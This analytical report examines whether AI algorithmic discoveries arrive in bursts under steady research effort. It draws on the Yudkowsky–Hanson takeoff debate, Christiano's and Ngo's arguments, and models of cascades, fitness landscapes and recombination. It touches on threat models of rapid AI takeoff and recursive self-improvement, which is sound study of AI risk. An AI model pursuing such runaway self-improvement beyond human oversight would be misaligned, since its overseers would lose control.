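# Uneven search spaces and clusters of discoveries in AI

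## The argument that one discovery makes the next easier

Progress in artificial intelligence comes partly from spending on more computer chips, data and staff, and partly from better algorithms, the step-by-step procedures by which a program learns, searches or calculates. Outsiders can track the supply of chips each quarter, but progress in algorithms is harder to track because nobody knows in advance where to look for the next good one or how much work it will take to find. Some writers on AI have argued that these discoveries should come in bursts even if researchers work at a steady pace, because one discovery can make the next one easier. If they are right, a decade with few discoveries is weak evidence that the following year will also have few.

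The argument uses three terms. A *search space* is the set of possible designs (programs, training methods, proofs) that a searcher explores to find better ones. *Search effort* is the number of attempts that people or machines make per unit of time. *Roughness* is how much the effort needed for an improvement varies across the space.

A home baker who makes one loaf every weekend is searching the space of bread recipes with a fixed amount of effort. More salt and a longer rise take a loaf or two each to get right. After that she may change flours and oven times for half a year and gain nothing. Then a neighbour lends her a heavy pot with a lid. Although she still bakes one loaf a week, the crust improves at once because the lid traps steam, and very wet doughs, which used to spread flat on the tray, become worth trying.

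Programming has the same unevenness, often in a more extreme form. Suppose a programmer must find the duplicates in a list of a million customer records. The obvious program compares every record with every other, which takes about 500 billion comparisons. The programmer could spend weeks tidying the code, and each change might save a tenth of the running time. Sorting the list first puts the duplicates side by side, and a good sorting method needs only about 20 million comparisons, roughly 25,000 times fewer. None of the small savings lead towards this improvement. Once the list is sorted, other jobs become faster too. Looking up one customer takes about twenty comparisons, where before it could take a million.

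### Cascades, cycles and insight

The best-known statement of the argument comes from a debate in late 2008 between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, and the economist Robin Hanson. They disagreed over whether an AI system might pull far ahead of everything else within weeks or even hours. Yudkowsky thought this was likely, partly because of a general account he gave of why a search need not progress smoothly. In *Surprised by Brains*, he imagined two observers arguing about early humans. The sceptic doubts that brains could design things faster than natural selection, which has to run millions of trials. The believer replies that how well one design works is evidence about how well others would, so a brain can skip most of the search space.

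In a follow-up, *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), Yudkowsky separated three ways in which one success can feed another.

A *cascade* is a run of discoveries in which each makes the next possible or easier. The historical example starts with farming. Farmers stay in one place and harvest on a regular calendar, so they can trade repeatedly. Repeated trade creates a need for records of debts, and those records led to writing. Farming also produced surpluses and cities, which let some people spend their whole lives on one subject. In a comment, Hanson agreed that writing belonged to this run of changes but found it implausible that writing was the main cause of the faster growth that followed.

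A *cycle* is a loop in which the output of a process becomes its input on the next round. Yudkowsky treats it as a very regular cascade in which the same step repeats, unlike the cascade from farming to writing, whose steps differ. His simplest example is a bond that pays $10 a year. An owner who spends the interest receives $30 over three years, while one who uses it to buy more bonds receives larger payments each year, so her total compounds. A cycle can also start to behave very differently when its strength passes a critical value, as the chain reaction in a pile of uranium does.

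An *insight* is a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve. Yudkowsky's example is Newton's calculus. In a cascade, a searcher moves from one solution to a neighbouring one, whereas an insight captures what is good about a solution in a form that also works far away from it. Calculus, for example, works on problems that have nothing to do with gravity. Insights can set off cascades, but they do not cycle, because nobody can repeat Newton's step and get a calculus twice as powerful. Even a blind search such as evolution sometimes finds something similar. The ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, could make a far wider range of proteins than it was making when it evolved.

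*Cascades, Cycles, Insight* also contains a parable that complicates this argument. Creatures that need to add numbers evolve the ability to add five, then the ability to add six to odd numbers, and they accumulate special cases until general addition would bring them no advantage. Easy local finds can remove the reason to look for the insight that would have covered them all. A search space with many easy improvements might therefore produce fewer bursts.

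A week later, in a post called *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky put the three ideas into a longer list and added roughness. He wrote that a searcher who applies constant pressure may pass through a long stretch of easy improvements and then enter a region of hard ones, or the other way round. The list also includes "resource overhangs", which are stocks of resources that become available all at once, and recursion, in which an AI redesigns its own algorithms. The post divides the speed of progress into three factors: the quality and number of nearby opportunities, the resources available to explore them, and how well the searcher uses those resources. In these terms, the claim about steady effort is that progress speeds up because the opportunities have changed, while resources and skill stay the same.

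### The premises

Yudkowsky did not write the argument out as a list of premises. Put that way, it needs five:

1. Searchers find improvements near what they already know.
2. The effort that an improvement costs varies widely across the search space.
3. Some finds lower the cost of others.
4. Searchers have not already taken the cheap improvements.
5. Search effort does not fall.

If all five hold, a search can go through a burst of progress with no increase in effort.

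The idea that improvements lie close to existing knowledge has a history in biology. Stuart Kauffman introduced the term "adjacent possible" in 1996 for the molecules that do not yet exist but are one reaction step away from those that do (*The dynamics of higher-order novelties*, 2023). Other writers have since applied it to inventions. *The dynamics of correlated novelties* (Tria, Loreto and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of video sharing, which was not feasible when internet connections ran at 14.4 kilobits per second. Each new molecule or invention brings more of them within one step.

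In the same paper, Tria and colleagues tested whether one novelty leads to another. They used four records of human activity: edits to Wikipedia pages, songs played on the site Last.fm, words in texts, and tags that users attach to photographs and bookmarks. For Wikipedia and Last.fm, they sorted the events into related groups, such as songs by one writer, and measured the time between events in the same group. They then shuffled each record and measured again. Related events were much more clustered in the real data than in the shuffled data, and this also held for single users.

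This is decent evidence that related novelties bunch, and weaker evidence that one causes the next. A novelty here may be a song that is new to one listener, which is very different from a discovery that is new to the world. A listener in the mood for one songwriter will also play several unfamiliar songs by that writer without any of them having led to the others. In all four records the overall rate of novelties fell over time, so novelties can bunch even as they become less frequent. When the researchers simulated a process in which each novelty merely adds new possibilities, the novelties did not bunch by subject. To produce that bunching, they had to make the simulated searcher more likely to pick something related to its last choice, which suggests that new possibilities do little to create a burst unless searchers pursue them.

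Of the five premises, the one that carries most weight is that some finds lower the cost of others. The premise that cheap improvements remain to be taken looks doubtful by itself, since a field that has searched steadily for years should have picked up whatever was cheap and close. The easiest way to rescue it is to suppose that the improvements have only just become cheap, because somebody found something that made them so. (Another way is to suppose that nobody was looking in that direction, which comes up again below.)

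A hypothetical example shows how this produces a burst of discoveries. Suppose a team makes ten attempts a week at problems where one attempt in a thousand succeeds. Its first discovery takes 100 weeks on average. If that discovery raises the success rate on three neighbouring problems to one in fifty, each takes about five weeks at the same pace. The team therefore solves three problems in about 15 weeks, after waiting nearly two years for the first discovery. Discoveries then become rare again, unless one of the three solutions has made other problems easier.

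So it matters a great deal how many other problems a typical discovery makes easier, and by how much. Hanson disagreed on this point, expecting insights to vary in scope roughly as a power law, with many that help on a few problems and a few that help on very many. He later compared a mind to New York City, whose land is worth trillions of dollars because of how people have organised it, although no one has a deep theory of why it works. He argued that cities improve as people get many details right, and that minds probably do too. On that view, discoveries help one another by small amounts and in all directions, and their combined effect grows fairly smoothly. The five premises are consistent with this view.

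### The rise of human intelligence

Yudkowsky's main example of a burst of progress under steady effort is human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their genetic material and separated only a few million years ago, yet their abilities differ enormously. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* guesses that skill at modelling other minds improved self-modelling, which supported recursion (thoughts nested inside thoughts), which enabled language, which brought politics, which rewarded outwitting one's rivals. Natural selection did not speed up, but one easy improvement led to another ("walking at a constant rate, we fell up the stairs") in a run that never started in the chimpanzee line.

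Yudkowsky also argued that if each improvement to the brain had made the next one harder, the later stages of human evolution should have taken far longer than the early ones. He pointed out that the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. This is suggestive at best, because the named species are arbitrary markers and nobody has a way to measure the cognitive distance between them.

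Yudkowsky acknowledged the limits of this evidence in the 2008 post, describing it as a sample of one from a process very different from human thought. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) discusses the difficulties at greater length. One is that search effort may not have been constant, as the argument assumes. Once early humans began to compete with their wits, more of the existing selection pressure would have fallen on brains and less on teeth or armour. That increase in search effort on brains could account for some of the acceleration without a cascade.

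A second difficulty is that the Moon landing is a poor measure of what a single brain can do, because humans far outnumber chimpanzees and can pass on knowledge through speech and writing. The gain from becoming able to accumulate knowledge at all may come only once for a species. The evidence is also subject to a selection effect. Observers exist only on planets where intelligence evolved, so an extremely unlikely run of luck would look the same to them as a normal outcome.

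The 2013 paper does describe how one genetic improvement can depend on another. If gene variant B helps only animals that already carry variant A, then A must become common before selection can favour B, and a variant C that needs both must wait for both. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* uses this to explain why human brains still look so much like enlarged chimpanzee brains. This is a clear case of one discovery making the next worthwhile, but it also shows that dependence can slow a search, because each improvement must wait for earlier ones to spread. Human researchers can build on a published result within days, so any such delay should be much shorter for them than for evolution.

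A more recent version of the argument appears on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* grants that brains in the human lineage got bigger and better gradually, but says that the gap in what those brains could achieve opened up quickly. It attributes the gap to a threshold effect, meaning a large change in results from a little more of the same underlying stuff. It also raises a narrower possibility, that several abilities may each have had to be good enough before the combination worked. From here on, *threshold effect* will have this narrower sense of a gain that appears only when several parts are all in place, with each part alone adding little. The page acknowledges that nobody knows which parts these were in the human case.

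Archaeology has weakened a popular argument for a sudden jump, the "revolution" in which people who already had modern bodies abruptly began to behave like modern humans. American Scientist's *Refuting a Myth About Human Origins* reports that some of this behaviour occurred much earlier, particularly in Africa, and that a growing number of archaeologists doubt there was any sweeping transformation.

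### Whether evolution was searching for intelligence

The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a different objection to the chimpanzee example in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He argued that evolution selected chimpanzees for success at being chimpanzees, which overlaps only a little with making technology, doing science or accumulating culture. So it would not be surprising if a few simple changes could have made them much better at science, since evolution had not been selecting for such changes. Selection also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing knowledge to the next generation, even if the group gains a lot. A process can produce steady improvement in the traits it selects for and sudden jumps in others. People who build AI systems aim directly at usefulness, so Christiano expected usefulness to improve much more smoothly.

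This reply mainly weakens one of the five premises, that easy improvements remain to be found. Evolution missed them because it wasn't selecting for them, but researchers who want better algorithms look for them deliberately and should find the easy ones as they go. The reply does much less to weaken the premise that one discovery makes another easier. A discovery can make an improvement easy to find while researchers are already looking for it, and the burst then begins at once.

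In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, examined Christiano's reply. He gave a 50% probability to the claim that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, but only 30% to the claim that humans will continually pursue every simple and powerful change to their AI systems. Researchers overlook things too, as when the field dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons*.

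Ngo then considered three explanations for why other animals lack advanced culture, and gave each a rough probability of being the most important:

- Culture is not very useful to a species without near-human general and social skills (40%).
- Culture would be useful, but evolution did not select for it directly (45%).
- Culture is too complex for such a species to acquire (15%).

Only the explanation about selection fits Christiano's reply well. That explanation is somewhat convincing, because language needs a listener as well as a speaker, and listeners must be able to trust what they hear. But many animals have evolved altruistic behaviour despite similar obstacles, often by starting among relatives. Under the other two explanations, which together get 55%, culture depends on skills that must come first.

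Simple arithmetic, which Ngo takes from work by Lewis and Laland, supports the explanation that culture was not yet useful. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, a chain of copying breaks at each step with probability 1 − *p*, so it lasts 1/(1 − *p*) steps on average. The average is ten steps at 90% accuracy, twenty at 95%, and a hundred at 99%. A small, gradual improvement in copying therefore makes knowledge survive much longer, without any sudden change in the animal.

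Ngo also raised a point specific to AI. If insights are worth more when researchers have more computing power, an insight that arrives late brings a larger jump than it would have earlier. He concluded that Christiano's argument is plausible but far from fully convincing, which seems about right.

In an exchange with Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky accepted that the curve should look somewhat different when people aim for general intelligence on purpose. But he argued that evolution, whatever it was selecting for, came upon a fairly small set of genetic changes that opened up a huge range of new abilities, so the space of possible minds must contain places where small changes have such large effects. It is hard to dispute that such places exist, but a single example is almost no help in estimating how often a search will reach one.

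It is unclear whether human intelligence arose through a cascade, because several explanations predict clever apes with a short fossil record behind them. In a 2008 dialogue by Yudkowsky, the believer lists six: learning that compounds during childhood, better machinery for abstraction, a brain able to control itself, a single missing part, a long sequence of changes, or all of these multiplying one another. A shift in selection pressure is another possibility.

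### What each explanation would leave behind

The history of algorithms has more cases and better dates than the fossil record, but the same confusion can arise unless the competing claims are kept separate. *Lumpiness* and *clustering* describe a record of advances, while *cascade*, *threshold effect* and *common cause* are explanations of it.

| Term | The claim | The trace in a dated record |
| --- | --- | --- |
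| Lumpiness | A few large advances make up most of total progress, whatever their timing | A handful of entries hold most of the gain, and still do if someone shuffles the dates |
| Clustering | Advances lie closer together in time than independent events at a steady rate would | More very short gaps than chance predicts, with long quiet stretches between |
| Cascade | Each advance makes the next possible or cheaper | Later advances use earlier ones, in an order that could not easily be reversed, and effort need not rise |
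| Threshold effect | A gain appears only when several parts are all in place | The parts turn up earlier with little effect; one jump follows the last part, and taking any part away undoes it |
| Common cause | An outside change, such as more effort, more computing power or a better searcher, brings several advances at once | Advances follow the change, often in unrelated areas and in no fixed order, and none needs the others |

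A record with one enormous advance every twenty years is lumpy but not clustered, while a record with many small advances in the same month is clustered but not lumpy. Chance also produces some clustering. If independent advances arrived at an average rate of one a year, about one gap in ten would be shorter than five weeks, so two results in the same month are very weak evidence that one made the other easier.

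An uneven search space can produce what looks like a cascade. If searchers reach a region where many problems happen to be easy, they will solve several in quick succession even though no solution helped with any other. Evidence that the problems could have been solved in any order would point to this explanation.

Cascade and common cause are the hardest pair to separate, because a famous result often brings both. It supplies a method that others can reuse, and it attracts people and money to the subject, which raises search effort. A citation shows that the later discoverer knew the earlier work, but not that the later discovery would have taken much more effort without it, as a cascade requires. If a second team independently reached the later result with similar effort and without the earlier one, the supposed link was probably weak. Papers on algorithms usually carry dates and list the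 results they build on, but few record how many attempts failed first.

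## Mathematical models of steady search and sudden progress

Papers rarely record failed attempts, so this example uses an invented team whose every attempt is counted. The team makes one attempt a week and has five improvements to find, one after another. On an uneven schedule, the expected waits are 100, 5, 5, 5 and 5 weeks. On an even schedule, each expected wait is 24 weeks, so both schedules total 120 weeks. If each wait matches its average, the uneven schedule brings discoveries in weeks 100, 105, 110, 115 and 120, with four of the five in the last 20 weeks. The even schedule brings them in weeks 24, 48, 72, 96 and 120, with only one in that period.

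In week 99, one team would have no discoveries and the other would have four, although both work equally hard and should finish at the same time. If each weekly attempt has a 1% chance of success, a team has a 37% chance of finding nothing in 100 weeks (0.99¹⁰⁰). If each attempt has a one in 24 chance, that figure falls to 1.4%. A long stretch without a discovery is therefore good evidence that the current problem is hard, but it gives no evidence about whether the next four are easy.

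The order of the waits matters as much as their size. If the four easy improvements had been available from the start, a sensible team would have made them first, in weeks 5, 10, 15 and 20, and then waited 100 weeks for the hard one. The models below differ mainly in what, if anything, prevents the easy improvements from being made before the hard one.

### How much bunching chance produces

Before looking for causes, one needs to know how much bunching would happen anyway. The usual benchmark is a Poisson process, in which events occur independently of one another at a constant average rate. If discoveries arrive at an average of one a year, the chance of exactly *m* in a given year is e^(−1)/*m*!, where e is about 2.718 and *m*! is the product of the whole numbers up to *m*. The chances of none, one and two are therefore 0.368, 0.368 and 0.184. What remains is the chance of three or more:

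1 − (0.368 + 0.368 + 0.184) = 0.080

A decade has ten calendar years, and each has a 0.920 chance of avoiding such a cluster. The chance that at least one of the ten has three or more discoveries is

1 − 0.920^10 ≈ 0.57

So more than half of all decades would contain a year with at least three times the average number of discoveries, even if no discovery helped another. Such a decade would also have, on average, between three and four years with no discoveries. The odds of a cluster are higher still if the twelve months can start on any date, as they can when people notice a cluster first and choose the dates afterward.

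Larger clusters are better evidence. By the same calculation, the chance that a decade includes a year with four or more discoveries is about 17%, and the chance of a year with five or more is under 4%. But the 4% figure applies to a field chosen in advance. Someone who follows twenty such fields for ten years has about an even chance of seeing a year with five or more discoveries in at least one of them, and people will write about that field rather than the others.

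### The branching number

The simplest way to add dependence is to suppose that each discovery directly brings about *k* others on average. Call *k* the *branching number*. One initial discovery leads to *k* others, those lead to *k*² more, and so on, so the expected size of the whole run, counting the first, is

1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1/(1 − *k*), provided *k* is below 1.

At *k* = 0.5 the average run has two discoveries, and at *k* = 0.9 it has ten. At *k* = 1 the average has no upper bound.

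Individual runs vary widely around these averages. If the number of direct follow-ups varies by chance in the same way as the yearly counts above, about 41% of initial discoveries have no follow-ups even at *k* = 0.9. A minority of very long runs brings the average to ten, with a standard deviation of 30. A field with a high branching number would therefore still look mostly quiet. The value of *k* also doesn't determine how fast a run unfolds. If each follow-up takes twenty years, a run of ten amounts to slow progress over a century.

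Yudkowsky took the idea from nuclear physics. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* describes the first controlled chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team produced at the University of Chicago on 2 December 1942. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. Physicists write *k* for the average number of neutrons from one splitting atom that cause another split. The team stacked uranium and graphite in layers, and Fermi had calculated that the pile would reach *k* = 1 between layers 56 and 57. As the team pulled out the last control rod in stages, the radiation rose and levelled off each time. After the final pull, it kept rising, doubling every two minutes. Fermi let the reaction run for 28 minutes, long enough for 14 doublings, or an increase of about 16,000 times.

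The pile had a *k* of 1.0006. At 0.9994, each stray neutron would have led to about 1,700 neutrons in total before the chain died out. A change of roughly a tenth of one percent in *k* separates a steady level of activity from exponential growth, even though each atom splits in the same way. Yudkowsky argued that a smooth change in how often ideas lead to other ideas could have an equally abrupt result.

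Yudkowsky also saw that the comparison is loose because discoveries, unlike neutrons, are all different and have no common unit in which to count them. A programmer who has sped up one line of code can't apply the same improvement to it again. He suggested looking at enough discoveries together that their differences matter less, and asking what the average is. In *Recursive Self-Improvement* he judged that human knowledge has built on itself with *k* above 1. But the number of people was also rising during the growth he described, as he partly acknowledged, so it is not a case of steady effort.

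Even with an agreed unit of discovery, the average number of offspring depends on how historians assign parents. If a historian lists 100 discoveries, gives each at most one parent, and finds that 20 have none, the other 80 are offspring and the average is 0.8. This method gives an average below 1 for any finite list, even one from the middle of an explosion, because the earliest discovery has no parent on the list and the latest have not yet had time to produce offspring. If another historian credits every influence and finds that discoveries typically draw on three earlier ones from the list, the average is about three. Citation counts have the same defect. Within a closed set of papers, the average number of citations received equals the average number of references given, so it mostly reflects the length of the reference lists.

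In principle, a historian can get round this by using the dates of discoveries. If discoveries are independent, the variance of the yearly counts equals their mean. In the branching model, over periods much longer than a typical run, the variance is 1/(1 − *k*)² times the mean, or four times at *k* = 0.5 and 100 times at *k* = 0.9. But changes in funding or computing power also make counts more variable, and a historian who ignored them would mistake a common cause for a high *k*.

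A constant *k* is a strong assumption, because opportunities for improvement run out. Yudkowsky gave the example of an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. Applied to its own code, it becomes perhaps 50% faster once and never improves again. Eurisko, an early AI program that could revise its own rules of thumb, made a few useful changes to them and then stalled. In both cases, one improvement helped with the next only briefly.

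### Landscapes in which progress slows

The biologist Sewall Wright introduced a much older picture of search, the *fitness landscape*. Every possible design is a place on a map, designs that differ by one change are neighbours, and height stands for quality. A searcher tries neighbouring designs and moves to one if it is higher.

*A Family of Fitness Landscapes Modeled through Gene Regulatory Networks* traces one extreme version of a fitness landscape, the "house of cards", to work by Kingman and by Kauffman and Levin. In this model, changing one part of a design gives it a new fitness unrelated to the old one. Each attempt is like drawing a number at random, and an improvement is a draw that beats all earlier ones. Each improvement raises the standard for later attempts without helping them reach it. The chance that attempt number *n* is an improvement is 1/*n*, since each of the *n* draws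 is equally likely to be the best. The first thousand attempts therefore produce about 7.5 new bests on average, and the following 999,000 produce about 6.9 more.

In this model, whether one attempt sets a record is independent of whether the previous one did, so records become rarer over time but cluster no more than chance would produce at that falling rate. A searcher who looks only at neighbouring designs eventually gets stuck on one that is better than all its neighbours but may be far from the best.

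Real designs are rarely that chaotic. Kauffman's later NK model has a dial for it. A design has *N* parts, and the contribution of each part depends on *K* others. At *K* = 0 the parts are independent and there is one peak. As *K* rises, so does the number of peaks. *Novelty Search Promotes Antigenic Diversity in Microbial Pathogens* used landscapes with ten parts and 1,024 designs, one of which had eight peaks at *K* = 2. A search that simply sought higher fitness did well on the smoother landscapes and considerably worse as *K* went up. (Ruggedness, in Kauffman's sense, refers to the number of peaks. Roughness, as used here, refers to uneven effort, which can occur with a single peak.)

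A search can be slow even when the landscape has only one peak. Artem Kaznatcheev, a computer scientist at Utrecht University, studies landscapes where a climber can never get stuck below the peak but may still take impossibly long to reach it. The classic example is the Klee-Minty cube. With 30 on/off switches, one upward path reaches the peak in at most 30 steps, but another takes more than a billion. Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014) found a similar problem for evolving populations in *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*. On many landscapes, the time a population needs to reach the target grows exponentially with the length of the genetic sequence, even where selection broadly favours changes towards that target.

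*When Is Local Search Both Effective and Efficient?*, a paper by Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez for the 2026 STACS conference on theoretical computer science, gives part of the answer to which landscapes are quick to climb. It considers landscapes in which the switches have an order of prerequisites. Once the earlier switches are right, the next one has a clear best setting, however the later ones are set. This is close to a mathematical version of a cascade. A climber who picks at random among the available improvements reaches the peak of such a landscape quickly, as do many other methods, in a number of steps that grows at most with about the square of the number of switches.

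A hill climber that always takes the steepest step can need exponentially many steps. The proof depends on how long a search method can leave an available improvement unused. A method that chooses among improvements at random makes each one fairly soon, but a greedy climber can put off a small, necessary change almost indefinitely while larger gains keep appearing elsewhere. If research works at all like this, a field that always pursues the biggest immediate gain could delay its own cascade of discoveries.

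The result holds only if the prerequisites run one way. If A is useful only with B and B only with A, neither is worth adopting first, and the landscape gets a second peak or a flat region. In this report's terms, one-way dependence allows a cascade, while mutual dependence produces a threshold effect. In *The computational complexity of progress*, the blogger malmesbury gives the example of landfills and rubbish collection, each of which is useless without the other.

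None of these single-peaked landscapes predicts a long period without improvements. Below the peak, at least one of the *n* possible single changes is always an improvement, so a team that tries changes at random waits at most *n* attempts on average for the next one. The search is hard because the team can keep finding small improvements without ever reaching the best design. Counting improvements would show steady progress, even though the design might be getting almost no closer to the peak.

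malmesbury applies the picture to technology and contrasts the laser, where each step followed from the last, with neural networks, which had to wait for cheap processors, then video games, then cheap graphics cards. It is a nice illustration, though nobody has measured either landscape. It is also an example of a common cause, since the graphics cards came from outside the search for better learning methods.

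### Klondike spaces

The psychologist Perkins, in *The Eureka Effect*, describes a kind of search space that does produce a long silence. In what he calls a *homing space*, most places offer some clue to the direction of the solution, so a searcher can follow improving results all the way. In a *Klondike space*, named after the gold rush, solutions are scarce and clues are mostly missing. Perkins lists four traps:

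- In a wilderness, there are very many possibilities and very few solutions.
- On a plateau, no neighbouring possibility looks better than another.
- In a canyon, the searcher explores a closed region that contains no solution.
- At an oasis, a promising near-solution holds the searcher's attention and leads nowhere.

In the Klondike space, a small homing space surrounds each solution. Once a search reaches a homing space, it converges fast. Perkins uses this to explain why breakthroughs come suddenly after a long search with little apparent progress. He stresses that the explanation applies equally to computers and to evolution, and has little to do with human minds.

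Perkins gives no formula, but a simple model with 20 switches produces the effect. Suppose every design scores zero until the first ten switches are right, and each of the other ten then adds to the score independently. Random attempts take 1,024 tries on average to get the first ten right. The remaining ten then take one try each, and about half of those tries improve the score. At one attempt a week, the team waits nearly 20 years and then makes about five improvements in ten weeks. The threshold causes this uneven schedule, which matches the opening example.

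The five late improvements may not count as a burst of discoveries, because they refine one solution and many historians would count them as a single advance. The model also gives no reason to think that a long period without progress means a breakthrough is close. If the attempts are random, a team that has already failed a thousand times still needs 1,024 more attempts on average. Failed attempts bring a team closer to success only if it keeps track of what it has tried and never repeats an attempt.

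### Building new things from old ones

Yudkowsky remarked that economists do not seem to ask where discoveries come from, but withdrew the remark after Hanson pointed him to Martin Weitzman's 1998 paper on "recombinant growth". In models of recombination, new things are combinations of existing ones, so each success becomes material for later attempts. This could make discovery accelerate, but adding parts also adds useless combinations, and their number grows quickly, as a small example shows.

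*Emergence of innovations in networked populations with reputation-driven interactions* (2023) uses a game in which players combine three items at a time. The six starting items allow 20 combinations, two of which produce something new, so a player who chooses at random needs ten attempts on average for the first success. Two lines of invention follow, in which each step requires an item from the previous step, and the final "crossover" requires products of both lines. By then a player has twelve items, which allow 220 combinations, and at most two of these produce the crossover. The expected wait for a player choosing at random has therefore risen to between 110 and 220 attempts, even though the earlier discoveries were necessary for the crossover.

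The best-known demonstration that recombination can speed up a search is *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (2004; journal version 2006), by the economist Brian Arthur and the computer scientist Wolfgang Polak. Their program built logic circuits, starting with a single component, a NAND gate, which outputs "false" only when both its inputs are true. At each step, the program wired together up to 12 existing components at random and compared the result with a list of useful functions, such as adding two numbers. If a circuit came closer to one of these functions than any earlier circuit, or did the same job with fewer parts, the program kept it and could use it as a component in later circuits.

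Within 250,000 steps, runs of the program had produced circuits that add two four-bit numbers. With a narrower list of goals suited to addition, the program found an eight-bit adder within 64,000 steps. There are more than 10^177,554 possible functions with as many inputs and outputs as an eight-bit adder, so random wiring alone would have had no realistic chance of finding one. The program succeeded because it could keep circuits it had found earlier.

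The circuits appeared at an uneven rate. Runs went for some time without meeting any goal exactly, and then certain key circuits led to others. After a circuit for OR appeared, circuits for OR with three, four and five inputs soon followed. A handful of circuits were used in a great many others, but most were used in few or none. Search at each step had the same fixed limit throughout, so extra searching does not explain the clusters.

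Arthur and Polak also removed the full adder, a circuit that adds two bits and a carried digit, from the narrower list of goals. The program then failed to find even a two-bit adder in a million steps. This is strong evidence that finding the two-bit adder depended on the full adder, much stronger than a sequence of dates could be. But it depended more on having the full adder as a goal than on having the finished circuit. With the full adder on the list, the program sometimes found the two-bit adder first, because partial progress towards one was useful for the other.

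The evidence that inventions bunch together is weaker than the evidence that they depend on earlier ones. Arthur and Polak describe the bunching from a chart with a logarithmic time axis, on which late events crowd together even when they arrive at a constant rate, and they do not test whether it exceeds what chance would produce. How the goals are counted also affects the bunching. The chart lists three-, four- and five-input OR separately, but someone who regarded them as one idea would see a single advance. When Arthur and Polak replaced the orderly goals with random ones, the program often failed to reach them. Bursts of this kind therefore seem to need a subject in which large solutions repeat the structure of small ones. This is true of much of mathematics and computing, but may not be true of every field.

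### Parts that become useful late

A new component may be of little use until others join it. Fink, Reeves and colleagues (2017), in *Serendipity and strategy in rapid innovation*, defined a component's usefulness as how many more products one can make with it than without it. They worked out how usefulness changes as a collection of components grows, using 79,258 English words made from letters, 56,498 recipes from 381 ingredients, and 1,158 software products made with 993 development tools.

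Their main result is a scaling law for the number of makeable products that contain a given component. When a collection grows from *n* components to *n*′, the average number of such products with *c* components in total grows by a factor of about (*n*′/*n*)^(*c* − 1). Doubling the collection therefore doubles the average number of two-component products, but multiplies the average number of ten-component products by 2^9, or 512. Nearly all complicated products are impossible to make at first, and then large numbers become possible as the collection grows.

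A kitchen with a third of the ingredients can make only 597 of the recipes, about 1%. In the full kitchen, cayenne appears in 7,950 recipes and cocoa in 4,801. But cayenne recipes tend to need more ingredients, so the small kitchen can make only about 40 of them, compared with about 86 cocoa recipes. A cook stocking a larder might reasonably pass over cayenne early on and later find it more useful than cocoa.

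Fink and colleagues compared two strategies for choosing which component to acquire next. A short-sighted strategy takes whatever is most useful now, and a far-sighted one takes whatever will be most useful in a complete collection. For recipes, the short-sighted strategy led by a factor of two at first, and the far-sighted one later led by the same factor. For software, the short-sighted strategy's early lead was about tenfold, but the far-sighted one still overtook it. For letters, there was almost no difference. A planner who invests in parts for complicated products can therefore expect few products at first and then a rapid rise, even when components arrive at a constant rate.

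That rise is smooth when averaged over all the orders in which components could arrive, but in a single order it happens in steps. If cayenne is the last ingredient to arrive, 7,950 recipes become possible at once, which is 14% of the total. The calculation counts what a cook could make from a complete recipe book, so it leaves out the work of discovering the recipes. An algorithm designer has no such book and, after acquiring a new component, still has to find out which of the many combinations work. The game with three-item combinations shows how much searching that can take.

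### Novelties that open further novelties

The model from Tria and colleagues applies the idea of the adjacent possible to attention. An urn contains balls of different colours, and each draw stands for an event, such as playing a song. The drawn ball goes back with ρ extra copies, so familiar things become more likely to recur. If its colour has never come up before, ν + 1 balls of colours not yet in the urn also go in, representing the possibilities that the novelty opens.

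After *N* draws that have revealed *D* different colours, from an urn that began with *N*₀ balls, the chance that the next draw is a novelty is the share of balls whose colours have not yet come up:

(*N*₀ + ν*D*) / (*N*₀ + ρ*N* + (ν + 1)*D*)

If ρ is larger than ν, copies of familiar colours come to dominate, and *D* grows in proportion to *N*^(ν/ρ). With ν = 1 and ρ = 2, each novelty adds two new possibilities, yet the number of draws must quadruple for the number of novelties to double. If ν is larger than ρ, novelties settle at a constant share of all draws, which is one half when ν = 3 and ρ = 1.

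So no setting makes the rate of novelty climb steadily, although every novelty opens several new possibilities. These compete for a fixed number of draws with one another and with items that have already been drawn. The new possibilities do slow the decline in the rate considerably. *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) contrasts this urn with an earlier one by Hoppe, in which one novelty doesn't make another more likely and the number of novelties grows only logarithmically. Going from a thousand draws to a million roughly doubles the number of novelties in Hoppe's urn, but multiplies it by about 32 in this urn when ν = 1 and ρ = 2.

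To produce clusters of discoveries by subject, the model needs a preference for related things. The number η represents this preference by reducing the weight of balls unrelated to the last draw. At η = 1 the searcher has no preference, and at η = 0.1 an unrelated ball is a tenth as likely to be drawn as a related one. With or without this preference, the urn models long periods without discoveries poorly. Every ball is new at the start, so the first draw is always a novelty, and the model cannot represent a field that goes decades before its first success.

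### Which assumptions give bursts

If a searcher tries designs at random and at a fixed rate, the expected wait for an improvement is proportional to the number of designs within reach divided by the number of those that are improvements. A discovery changes both numbers. It shortens the wait only if the number of improvements grows by a larger factor than the number of designs, or if it lets the searcher rule out some designs, as an insight does.

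| Model | What a success changes | Pattern under steady effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| House-of-cards landscape | Raises the standard for the next improvement | Slowdown, then a halt on a local peak |
| One peak, with one-way prerequisites | Makes the next change worthwhile | Frequent gains; total time depends heavily on the search method |
| Klondike space | Brings the searcher to where clues exist | Long silence, then quick refinements of one solution |
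| Circuits built from circuits | Adds a reusable part | Slow start, then groups of related finds |
| Recipes from a growing larder | Adds an ingredient that combines with the others | Accelerating growth in what is possible |
| Urn with new colours | Opens possibilities and strengthens habits | Falling or constant rate; bunches by subject if the searcher prefers related things |

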